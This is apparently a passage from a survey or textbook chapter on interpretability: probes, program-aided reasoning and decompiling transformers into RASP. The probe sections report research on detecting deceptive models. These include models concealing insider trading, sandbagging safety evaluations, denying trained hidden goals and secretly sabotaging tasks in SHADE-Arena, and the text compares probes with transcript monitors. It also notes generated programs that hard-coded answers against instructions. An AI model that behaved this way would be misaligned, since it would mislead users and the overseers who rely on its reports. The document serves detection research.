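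A more serious risk is overfitting. A probe fitted on a few hundred texts can match the labels by luck, because it can combine thousands of entries. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights to the loss and evaluate the probe only on new texts.

### AUROC

Accuracy depends on the threshold above which a score counts as a positive. Many studies instead use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three reports with a short field goal, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two reports without one. The positive has the higher score in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

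A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting when AI agents falsify something, with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold where 1% of neutral turns would raise a false alarm, the probe caught only 18.9% of the falsifying agents' runs. Allowing 2% raised this to 56.8%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than anyone could investigate. Even a 1% rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless turns.

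### Early probes

The name "probe" comes from work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure a network's temperature in many places at once. They trained a probe at each stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what a photograph showed. The probes' error rate was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with an almost perfectly steady decline in between.

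A layer can only pass on or lose information about the photograph, but it can make what it passes on easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same file printed as raw computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape. A linear probe is very simple, so it succeeds only if the information was easy to read in the original input or the earlier layers have made it so.

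Even a simple probe can score well on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through a network's random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good score therefore has to be compared with a baseline before it counts as evidence that the network has learned something.

Researchers began probing language models at about the same time, and for several years they concentrated on BERT. Ferrando and colleagues recount that probes recovered entire parse trees from its activations with good precision, whereas individual attention heads had matched only single grammatical relations. Other probes suggested that parts of speech become readable in earlier layers than the links between phrases that refer to the same thing. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a model trained only to predict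 words had learned information about grammar without being given grammatical labels, but they did not show that BERT used this information.

### Concepts as directions

The usual explanation for why such a simple classifier works on a large neural network is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early sign came from word vectors in 2013. Taking the vector for "Madrid", subtracting "Spain" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", as if one direction stood for being a capital.

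*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum in which each concept present in the text contributes one vector to the activation. If each concept has a direction d and a strength a, the activation is

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

and the probe's score, leaving out b, is

w · x = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + … + aₙ(w · dₙ)

A probe for the first concept works if w · d₁ is large and the other products are close to zero. In the example above, suppose the model represents "the shortest field goal was under 22 yards" along (1, 0) and "the match went to overtime" along (1, 2). The activation (1, 0.5) is then 0.75 times the first direction plus 0.25 times the second. The weights (2, −1) give 2 for the short field goal and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0 for overtime. The score of 1.5 therefore comes entirely from the field goal, and the probe would give the same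 score if the match had ended in normal time.

The probe's weights in this example don't point along the concept's own direction. They tilt away from (1, 0) to cancel the interference from overtime. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, note that this makes logistic regression an unreliable way of finding the direction itself. They propose a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

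θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If overtime is equally common in both groups, it cancels out and leaves a vector along (1, 0). The better method for detection varies. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better than the difference of means did, but the difference of means detected sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) better.

The features that Kamath and colleagues used to explain attention scores also rest on the linear representation hypothesis, but a sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels. Probes are more convenient when researchers already know what they are looking for. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

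### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark looked for such a direction for truth in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements that the models could very likely classify correctly as true or false, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", along with claims about cities and the meanings of Spanish words. They also included negated statements and statements joined with "and" or "or".

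Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide where to probe. They gave the model a prompt that asked whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The activations that most affected the answer were at the city's name, at the very end of the prompt, and at the end of the statement and the full stop after it. The models seemed to summarise the statement at its end, so Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes to the activations at the full stop.

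In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, even though the two sets of statements have little in common besides being true or false.

The results can't all be explained by the probes detecting text the model gave a high probability. True statements are often more likely than false ones, but negation can reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gave France a higher probability than any other country, though that makes the statement false. For negated claims about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was −0.63. Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on statements like these.

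The direction for truth was more general in some models than in others. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds shared one direction. Fitting a probe to both kinds at once improved its performance on other topics, so this is a useful precaution that takes little extra work. Marks and Tegmark also made the models treat false statements as true by adding the direction to their activations. But they studied only simple, uncontroversial facts, so their probes may have measured something closer to "commonly believed" than to "true".

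Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why a model trained only to predict text would learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, a model that can tell them apart will predict the next words better. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It soon memorised individual facts, and over a much longer period it learned to separate true and false statements linearly, which reduced its prediction error.

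### From falsehood to deception

A false statement is not always a lie, and a model can deceive without saying anything false. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. They worked with Llama 3.3 70B, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe their training method in detail:

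1. Tell the model either "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
2. Under both instructions, insert the same true statement as the model's response, for example one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
3. Record the activations on the response, leaving out its last five tokens.
4. Fit a logistic probe that predicts which instruction the model received.

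The words of the response are the same in both cases, so the probe can't use them to tell the cases apart. Dropping the last five tokens removes the part that determines whether the statement is true. After "The blue whale is the", a deceptive speaker could still say "smallest". The probe can therefore use only what the instruction changed in the model's state. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the probe, it reads the residual stream after layer 22.

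Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on much more complicated behaviour. The model concealed insider trading in one setting and deliberately did badly on safety evaluations in another. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on both, which is a good result because neither setting looks much like the short statements of fact it was trained on.

They also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2%. The AUROC figures should be unchanged because they don't depend on a threshold, but 73.2% is a better guide to how the probe would work as an alarm.

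Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the two instructions affects a probe's performance more than any other choice. They trained 2,000 probes on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer. Researchers dispute what such a probe's score measures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth and deception, and each failed at least one check of whether it confused truth with something else.

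Deception also probably has more than one direction. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive arguments from honest ones, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70–80% accuracy on those with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained to reason.

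### Probes from a handful of examples

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could produce as much deception as they wanted by asking the model for it. If a deployed model misbehaved on its own, its developers might have millions of harmless transcripts and only three or four bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how to fit a probe in that situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2025).

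Tyagi and Heimersheim used activations from Gemma 2 9B to detect spam emails and activations from Llama 3.3 70B to detect dishonest answers. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that first checks what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. In both tasks, they kept only cases where the model could give the right answer.

Tyagi and Heimersheim fitted probes with between 1 and 10 positive examples. They used either the same number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). When negatives far outnumber positives, an ordinary probe could get a low loss by labelling everything negative. For their linear probes, they therefore weighted the loss so that the two classes counted equally. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email would count 350 times as much.

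Averaged over the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. The extra negatives probably helped because ordinary text is varied, so a few examples of it don't represent well what the probe should ignore.

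Doubling the number of positive examples with spam written by GPT-4o mini helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Using synthetic spam to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the machine-written emails. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positive examples.

These results are encouraging, but the paper's title overstates them. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the benefit of extra negative examples did not clearly carry over to spam text messages. There, the AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 3.1 points. The averages also cover the probes that turned out to work best, which would be hard to identify in advance with three examples of misbehaviour.

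### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

*Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, takes the opposite approach and uses as much data as possible. Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target as a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes is false. This is narrower than deception. As Anthropic points out on its Alignment Science blog, a lie detector only scores assertions, and a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false.

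Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, a reader can identify the falsehood from the transcript or common knowledge, for example because the model contradicts the result of a search it has just run. Most end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the model answers truthfully or falsely. These labels take little work because the same transcript can train probes on any competent model. The important test was whether the probes would also work on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript.

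Hollinsworth and colleagues compared linear probes with more complex ones. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers. In many tests they asked the model a follow-up question and scored both possible replies, "Yes" and "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of anything in the conversation that would raise or lower both scores.

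#### Hidden goals

For the hardest test, the researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One, for example, made up citations when answering questions about AI safety. Each version also truthfully denied goals it did not have. The researchers removed the model's reasoning, so the probe received only the activations on the conversation and the denial.

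The axial probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on two models that secretly assumed the user was a woman or a man, and only 0.63 on one that deliberately did badly at maths. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. In their own tests, the Apollo-style probe had a balanced accuracy close to chance, and a new probe they designed for follow-up questions reached 0.65. Balanced accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but the improvement looks large.

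Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not have believed that it had the hidden goal, in which case there was no lie to detect. As evidence, they found that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, but researchers need independent evidence of what a model believes before they can use it to excuse a probe's failures.

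Context strongly affected how well the probe worked on a model that steered paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a false-positive rate of 2%. When the prompt described the user as being on the free tier, where the model behaved normally, the probe caught only 2%, so anyone who tested the model only as a free user would have missed the goal.

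A simpler method did about as well on hidden goals. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this self-report method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The words of a denial didn't show whether the model had lied, but its output probabilities and activations both contained information about this.

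#### Hints, censorship and sabotage

Another test used multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers added a hint that pointed to a different answer, then tested whether the axial probe could detect when the model had abandoned its original answer. The probe and self-report were both nearly perfect on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. The probe did better than self-report on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and two of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

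They also put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China. On all but the smallest model, every type of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This test left out answers that the judge, another language model, found only partly deceptive, so it was easier than monitoring real conversations.

The probes had a clearer advantage in catching sabotage. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces, agents carried out an ordinary task while secretly following instructions to do something else. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions without seeing its reasoning. The gap was much wider at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than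 Kimi K3 did from reading the transcript. The probe also cost far less to run.

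## The case for having the model write and run code

A probe might show that a model's activations contain the shortest distance in a match report, but it wouldn't show the steps that led from the report to 21. Another approach, which researchers call program-aided reasoning, is to have the model write the steps as a program and have an interpreter such as Python run it.

The argument for treating the program as an explanation is that an interpreter runs it to produce the answer. When a model reasons in prose instead, nothing forces its answer to follow from that reasoning. Anyone with a copy of the program can also run it again and check the steps that led to the answer, which makes the answer highly auditable.

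### A program for the field goals

For the report with field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, a model might write this:

```python
field_goals = [27, 21, 25]    # yards, in the order of the report
shortest = field_goals[0]
for distance in field_goals[1:]:
    if distance < shortest:
        shortest = distance
answer = shortest
```

Python starts with 27 as the shortest distance, replaces it each time it finds a smaller one in the rest of the list, and returns 21.

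An auditor can start by reading the program to check that the list contains every field goal in the report and nothing else. If the model had written `answer = field_goals[1]` instead of the loop, the program would also return 21, but a reader would see that it just takes the second number. A reader can also see that this program keeps a running minimum rather than sorting the list or comparing the distances in pairs. An auditor couldn't tell these methods apart by predicting the model's answers.

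Rerunning the program gives 21 every time. The auditor can then change an input. Replacing 21 with 31 makes the program return 25, and replacing 27 with 17 makes it return 17. Researchers make the same changes to a model's prompt, but the model may then switch to a different procedure, while the program's procedure stays fixed.

Single lines are just as easy to test. Printing `shortest` after each pass through the loop shows which pass set it to 21. An empty list causes an error on the second line, so the program would crash on a match without field goals.

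The program shows only what happens after the model has written the list. If the report also mentioned a missed kick from 19 yards, the model would have to recognise that it doesn't count, and the program would not show that decision. The explanation also covers only this match, since the model may write a different program for the next one. Even for this match, the code may not reveal the model's own reasoning, because a model can solve the problem in its reasoning text before it writes any code. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examines this behaviour.

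### PAL and Program of Thoughts

Two groups published this method in November 2022 to improve on chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A model that reasons in prose has to do the arithmetic as well as plan the solution, and small errors add up. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it gets 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), while a Python loop does all 50 correctly.

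In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave a few worked examples to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Each example paired a question with a program and left out the final answer. Codex then wrote a similar program for a new question, and Python ran it.

The examples used descriptive variable names, such as `money_left = money_initial - money_spent`. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, but the model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0% when the examples used single letters instead. Adding comments in plain English raised it to 69.0%. Descriptive names help auditors read a program, and they also seem to help the model write a correct one.

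*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used almost the same method as Gao and colleagues. It concentrated on maths and finance, while Gao and colleagues also applied theirs to dates, tables and rows of coloured objects. When Chen and colleagues prompted a model without examples, it sometimes put its reasoning in comments, which the interpreter skips, so they lowered the probability of the comment symbol.

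They also let the model finish some multiple-choice problems in prose. In one, a program calculated that two trains would meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then had to work out the clock time. The trains set off at 11:00, so the right answer is 13:03, but because the model did this step in prose, an auditor would have to check it by hand.

They examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of them the program had the wrong values in its variables, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both. They judged the other 5% to be correct after all. Because wrong values were more common than wrong logic, an auditor checking the field goals should probably compare the list with the match report before studying the loop.

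The scores from these papers are out of date. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, Codex solved 72.0% with PAL and 65.6% with chain of thought. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, the gap grew much wider, with PAL at 61.2% and chain of thought at 23.1%. GPT-4 later solved 97.2% of the original problems by writing programs, but also 92.0% in prose.

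### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

The 2022 methods were designed for accuracy, while Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had explanation in mind from the start. Their paper, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, opens with a maths problem to which a model answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in the reasoning it had just written.

The method has two stages. In the first, called translation, the model breaks the question into smaller ones in English, notes which depend on which, and gives the words of the problem or the outside knowledge that support each. It then writes code for each smaller question. In the second stage, a deterministic solver, which always gives the same output for the same input, runs the code.

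For the match report, the first small question would be "What were the distances?", with the relevant sentences quoted beside it. The second would be "Which is the smallest?", with a note that it depends on the first. The quotations help with the most common kind of error Chen and colleagues found, because a reader can see where each value is supposed to come from.

The solver can be something other than Python. In one set of questions about families, the model is given a story in which Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The model writes down the two relationships, and a small program uses a table of family rules to work out that Vincent is Gabrielle's grandson. Lyu and colleagues also used the languages Datalog, for logical deduction, and PDDL, for planning the actions of household robots.

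"Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" guarantees that the code is a faithful explanation of how the solver got the answer. It doesn't claim that the translation stage is interpretable. The guarantee also doesn't cover the English notes, since nothing in the main experiments forced them to match the code. The answer can still be wrong. For example, to decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies the two densities and the solver compares them. If the model gets a density wrong, the code still shows exactly how the solver reached its conclusion.

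*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar method for logic puzzles, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. This conflates faithfulness with correctness. Lyu and colleagues are right to separate them, because an auditor most needs a faithful record when the answer is wrong.

The method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. Those scores also come from old models, but they were early evidence that a method can be easier to check without being less accurate.

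### Chain of Code

Many questions are hard to put into code. Suppose a user asks how many field goals the reporter thought were lucky. Counting is easy to program, but nobody can write a reliable `sounds_lucky(sentence)` function in ordinary Python.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, let the model write such a line anyway. The system then works through the program like this:

1. Python tries to run the next line.
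2. If that works, the system records the new values of the variables.
3. If it fails, the model receives the question, the earlier lines and the record so far, and writes what the new values should be.
4. Python carries on from those values.

In the field goal example, the model would judge each sentence and Python would do the counting. The record of the run shows what changed at every line of code, so an auditor who disagrees with the total can find the sentence responsible. The record fully explains the lines that Python ran, but it doesn't explain why the model judged a sentence as it did, and the model might judge the same sentence differently the next time.

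Li and colleagues tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 varied reasoning tasks, using an OpenAI model from 2022. The method scored 84%, compared with 72% for chain of thought. Accuracy fell to 48% when only Python could run the code and to 57% when only the model could. The scores are out of date, but mixing code with the model's own judgements is still a sensible way to handle questions like the one about luck.

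### Notation or execution?

In program-aided reasoning, the model writes code instead of prose, and an interpreter does the calculating. Either change could account for the higher scores. For example, writing code might make a model plan more carefully, even if nobody ran it.

Gao and colleagues made an early attempt to separate writing a program from executing it. When Codex had to work out the result of its own program instead of having it run, its score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. This result covers one model on one benchmark. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) later divided symbolic problems similarly into planning and execution, with either the model or an outside solver handling the execution.

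The most thorough test is by Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared three routes to an answer:

- Prose: the model reasons in ordinary language and may not use code.
- Simulated code: the model writes a Python program, works through it in text and gives the result.
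- Executed code: Python runs the program that the model wrote for the simulation.

The 40 tasks include arithmetic, sorting, finding paths through networks and planning the shortest round trip. All have a single answer that a computer can check. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, which makes 20,034 comparisons. These are the percentages they got right:

| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
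|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
| Codestral 2508 | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| All six | 17.21 | 17.37 | 48.84 |

Going from prose to simulated code changes the notation, but the model still does the calculating. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), so any benefit from the notation alone was tiny. Going from simulated to executed code keeps the same program and changes only what runs it. Accuracy rose by 31.47 points (95% confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71). The gain therefore came from execution, which requires code because an interpreter can't run prose.

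Tong and colleagues also split the second gap into two parts:

simulation's extra errors = P(Python right, model wrong) − P(Python wrong, model right)

Python got the right answer and the models got the wrong one on 33.08% of the programs. The reverse happened on only 1.61%, so Python's accuracy was 31.47 points higher. Python got the right answer from 48.84% of the programs overall, which means the models went wrong on about two-thirds of the programs that worked.

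In at least 34.69% of the runs (33.08% plus 1.61%), the model's answer differed from what its own program returned. Unless the program is run, then, there is little reason to assume that a program printed above an answer produced that answer or explains it.

#### How far the result reaches

Scores varied widely around the average from task to task. On six optimisation problems for which no fast exact method is known, simulated code scored 16.8% and executed code 69.7%. On ten other tasks, some of which involved sorting, all three routes scored zero. Python can sort a list, so the models probably misinterpreted those tasks or gave their answers in the wrong form, and running the code can't fix either problem.

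Of the failures with code execution, 70% were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer. The rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a clean run as evidence that a program is correct.

Tong and colleagues also claim that prose contains no useful information missing from the code, but their evidence for this is weaker. They prove that code does at least as well as prose in a simple linear model, but the proof assumes that prose contains the same information as the code plus irrelevant variation in wording. They also had models translate code back into prose and use the translation to answer the question. The translations did about as well as the original prose overall, but in a more detailed test on Claude Haiku 4.5 they did worse every time. In one version, accuracy was 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with translated code and 56.5%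 with the original prose. The comparison between simulated and executed code doesn't depend on this claim.

A bigger doubt is whether the result applies to newer models. Tong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on a subset of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, scoring 42.57% in prose, 41.43% with simulated code and 54.01% with executed code. The executed-code score counts only 324 of the problems, but it would still be the highest, at 50%, if the other 26 were all wrong.

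Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.73%, 73.42% and 77.54%, but on 330, 158 and 138 problems respectively, so the percentages don't compare the routes fairly. They appear to show a large benefit from the notation and a small one from execution, the opposite of the main result. The model got 174 problems right in prose and 107 with executed code. These results don't support a firm conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

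As models get better at working through code themselves, running it may improve accuracy less and less on short problems. The auditability argument wouldn't weaken in the same way, because anyone can check a result by rerunning the program in Python. If a model only simulates the program, an outsider can't be sure it did so correctly this time, even if it almost always does.

### The records that agents leave

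In 2022 researchers had to show models worked examples to get them to write programs. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, place PAL and Program of Thoughts in an early stage of tool use, when developers relied on prompts. Developers later trained models on examples of tool use, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for using tools well, which includes not using them when they aren't needed.

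Running code is now routine for agents. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that calls the model, runs its tools and feeds the results back to it. An agent asked for the shortest field goal of a season could open every match report, write a script to extract the distances, run it, fix an error and run it again before answering.

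An agent that writes and runs code leaves far more to inspect than one short program. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts scripts, tests, execution traces and logs among the things an agent's code produces or uses. In the example of the season's field goals, an auditor could see which files the agent opened, what was wrong with the first script and what the final one returned. The survey excludes the model's internal reasoning from what it calls code, so even a complete log of an agent's actions does not record its reasoning.

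*Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (Biswas, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows what such records can reveal. One model writes a Python program for each multiple-choice question. The program sends several prompts to a second, small model and picks an option from its replies. The researchers saved the programs, information about the calls, and three answers: the small model's answer without help, its answer through the program, and the answer of the model that wrote the program.

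The programs raised the small models' average accuracy from 38.11% to 66.21%, excluding cases where a model had got nothing right on its own. This figure needs care because the records show that each question took about seven calls to the small model instead of one, and one question took 90, although the instructions allowed ten. Some programs also contained hard-coded answers, which the instructions prohibited. In the field-goal example, such a program would be just `answer = 21`. It would be a faithful account of what Python did and explain nothing, but an auditor would notice it immediately.

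The audit also found failures in the step that extracts answers from the small model's replies. That step takes the first standalone capital letter as the answer, so a reply beginning "A desert is dry" would count as a vote for option A. No one could have found these failures from the final scores alone.

Rerunning an agent's work is harder than rerunning six lines of Python. The auditor needs the original input files and the same software versions, and a program that calls a model or searches the web may return something different the second time. Biswas and colleagues saved the programs but not all the settings for their main runs. The code may also be unsafe. Chen and colleagues stopped their model's programs from importing extra modules because a generated program could delete files. An auditor should rerun an agent's scripts in an isolated environment.

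## The case for recovering programs from the network

When a model writes a Python program to find the shortest field goal, the program explains what Python did, but the network that wrote it is still hard to interpret. Some researchers try to describe the network's own computation as code. If the network found the shortest field goal itself, such a program would show whether it sorts the distances, keeps a running minimum or does something else. Anyone could test the program by comparing its outputs with the network's on new inputs.

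Two projects have made the most progress in recovering programs from networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned small transformers into complete programs. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked on language models with up to 3 billion parameters, but their programs describe only which tokens individual heads attend to.

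### RASP, a language shaped like a transformer

Python is a poor language for describing a transformer. The loop in the field goal program looks at one distance at a time and takes more steps for a longer list, while a transformer processes all positions at once and always has the same number of layers. RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, only has operations that a transformer can imitate. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Every RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text, and most of the work falls to three kinds of operation:

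- An element-wise operation applies the same function at every position, as a feed-forward layer does.
- `select` compares the key at every position with the query at every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The resulting table of ones and zeros corresponds roughly to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes the positions that `select` marked and averages the values there. A `select` and an `aggregate` together correspond roughly to an attention head.

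If `distance` holds 27, 21 and 25, this program finds the shortest:

```
smaller  = select(distance, distance, <)
rank     = selector_width(smaller)
shortest = aggregate(select(rank, 0, ==), distance)
```

The first line marks, for each distance, all the smaller distances. The function `selector_width` counts the marks, which gives 2 for the 27, 0 for the 21 and 1 for the 25. The last line selects the position with a count of 0 and averages the single distance there, so every position ends up with 21. The program has no loop, and the same three lines would work for forty distances.

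The program fails in a language model, though, because the model masks later tokens. Neither the 27 nor the 21 has a smaller distance before it, so both get a count of 0, and the last line returns their average, 24. The version of RASP in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) applies the mask by default, so a query can match only keys at its own position or earlier.

Zhou and colleagues used RASP to study length generalisation, a model's ability to handle inputs longer than any it saw in training. They conjectured that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP program solves the task. The conjecture makes sense if the network learns that program, since the program works at any length. But the fact that a transformer can run a program doesn't show that it learned that program in training.

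### Networks built to be readable

Turning a program into a transformer is easier than recovering a program from one. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) describes a compiler that converts RASP code into transformer weights. Researchers therefore know what procedure the resulting network follows and can check whether an interpretability method recovers it. A method that succeeds on compiled networks may still fail on ordinary ones, because the compiler arranges the weights to mirror a program and nothing in ordinary training requires this.

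Another option is to design a network that is easy to convert into a program after training. Friedman, Wettig and Chen did this in 2023 with a modified transformer that can be turned into discrete, readable code. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which they push towards discrete choices during training. They then extract code with statistical tests and symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data. Their method also works on some tasks with continuous intermediate values, which discrete programs handle badly.

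These designs could be valuable if developers adopted them, but they can't explain a model already trained in the usual way. They also don't show whether ordinary training produces anything like a program, which is the question Huang and colleagues set out to answer.

### Translating a whole transformer

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers with one to four layers. Each model learned a single task, such as sorting a list of numbers or finding the most frequent letter in a string. They trained the models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on inputs of length up to 150.

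#### The exact translation

Their language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), differs from the original RASP mainly in how it treats attention. Its `select` gives every pair of positions a score instead of a one or a zero, and its `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores and takes a weighted average, as a real attention head does. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself.

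At the start of the network, the residual stream is the sum of a token part and a position part. A head's score for two positions multiplies one stream by the other, so it splits into four terms:

score = token with token + token with position + position with token + position with position

Kamath and colleagues split attention scores in a similar way, but they used learned features that somebody then had to label. Here the parts are tokens and positions.

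Each of the four terms becomes a `select` line. Two `aggregate` lines follow, one for tokens and one for positions. The feed-forward layer becomes an element-wise operation, and each variable has a `project` line that converts it into logits. A one-layer, one-head transformer becomes a 13-line program.

Deeper networks give much longer programs, because a later head can combine any two variables from the layers before it. With four heads in each layer, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, and the fourth layer starts with 2,000 of them. Each of its four heads needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, for a total of 4 × 2,000², or 16 million lines. The whole program gives the same outputs as the network, but at 16,201,616 lines it is too long for anyone to read.

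The translation is exact only under an assumption about layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward layer. This step divides the vector by its standard deviation, which changes with the input, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant would do almost as well:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β ⇒ (x − mean) × γ′ + β

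Here γ and β are parameters of the original network, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ′ is the new constant. The researchers train γ′ for each normalisation step and then check whether the network behaves as before. Most of their results depended on this check.

#### Pruning the program

The next task is to find a short program inside the long one. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to every connection in the network and train the gates to minimise

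difference from the original outputs + λ × number of connections kept

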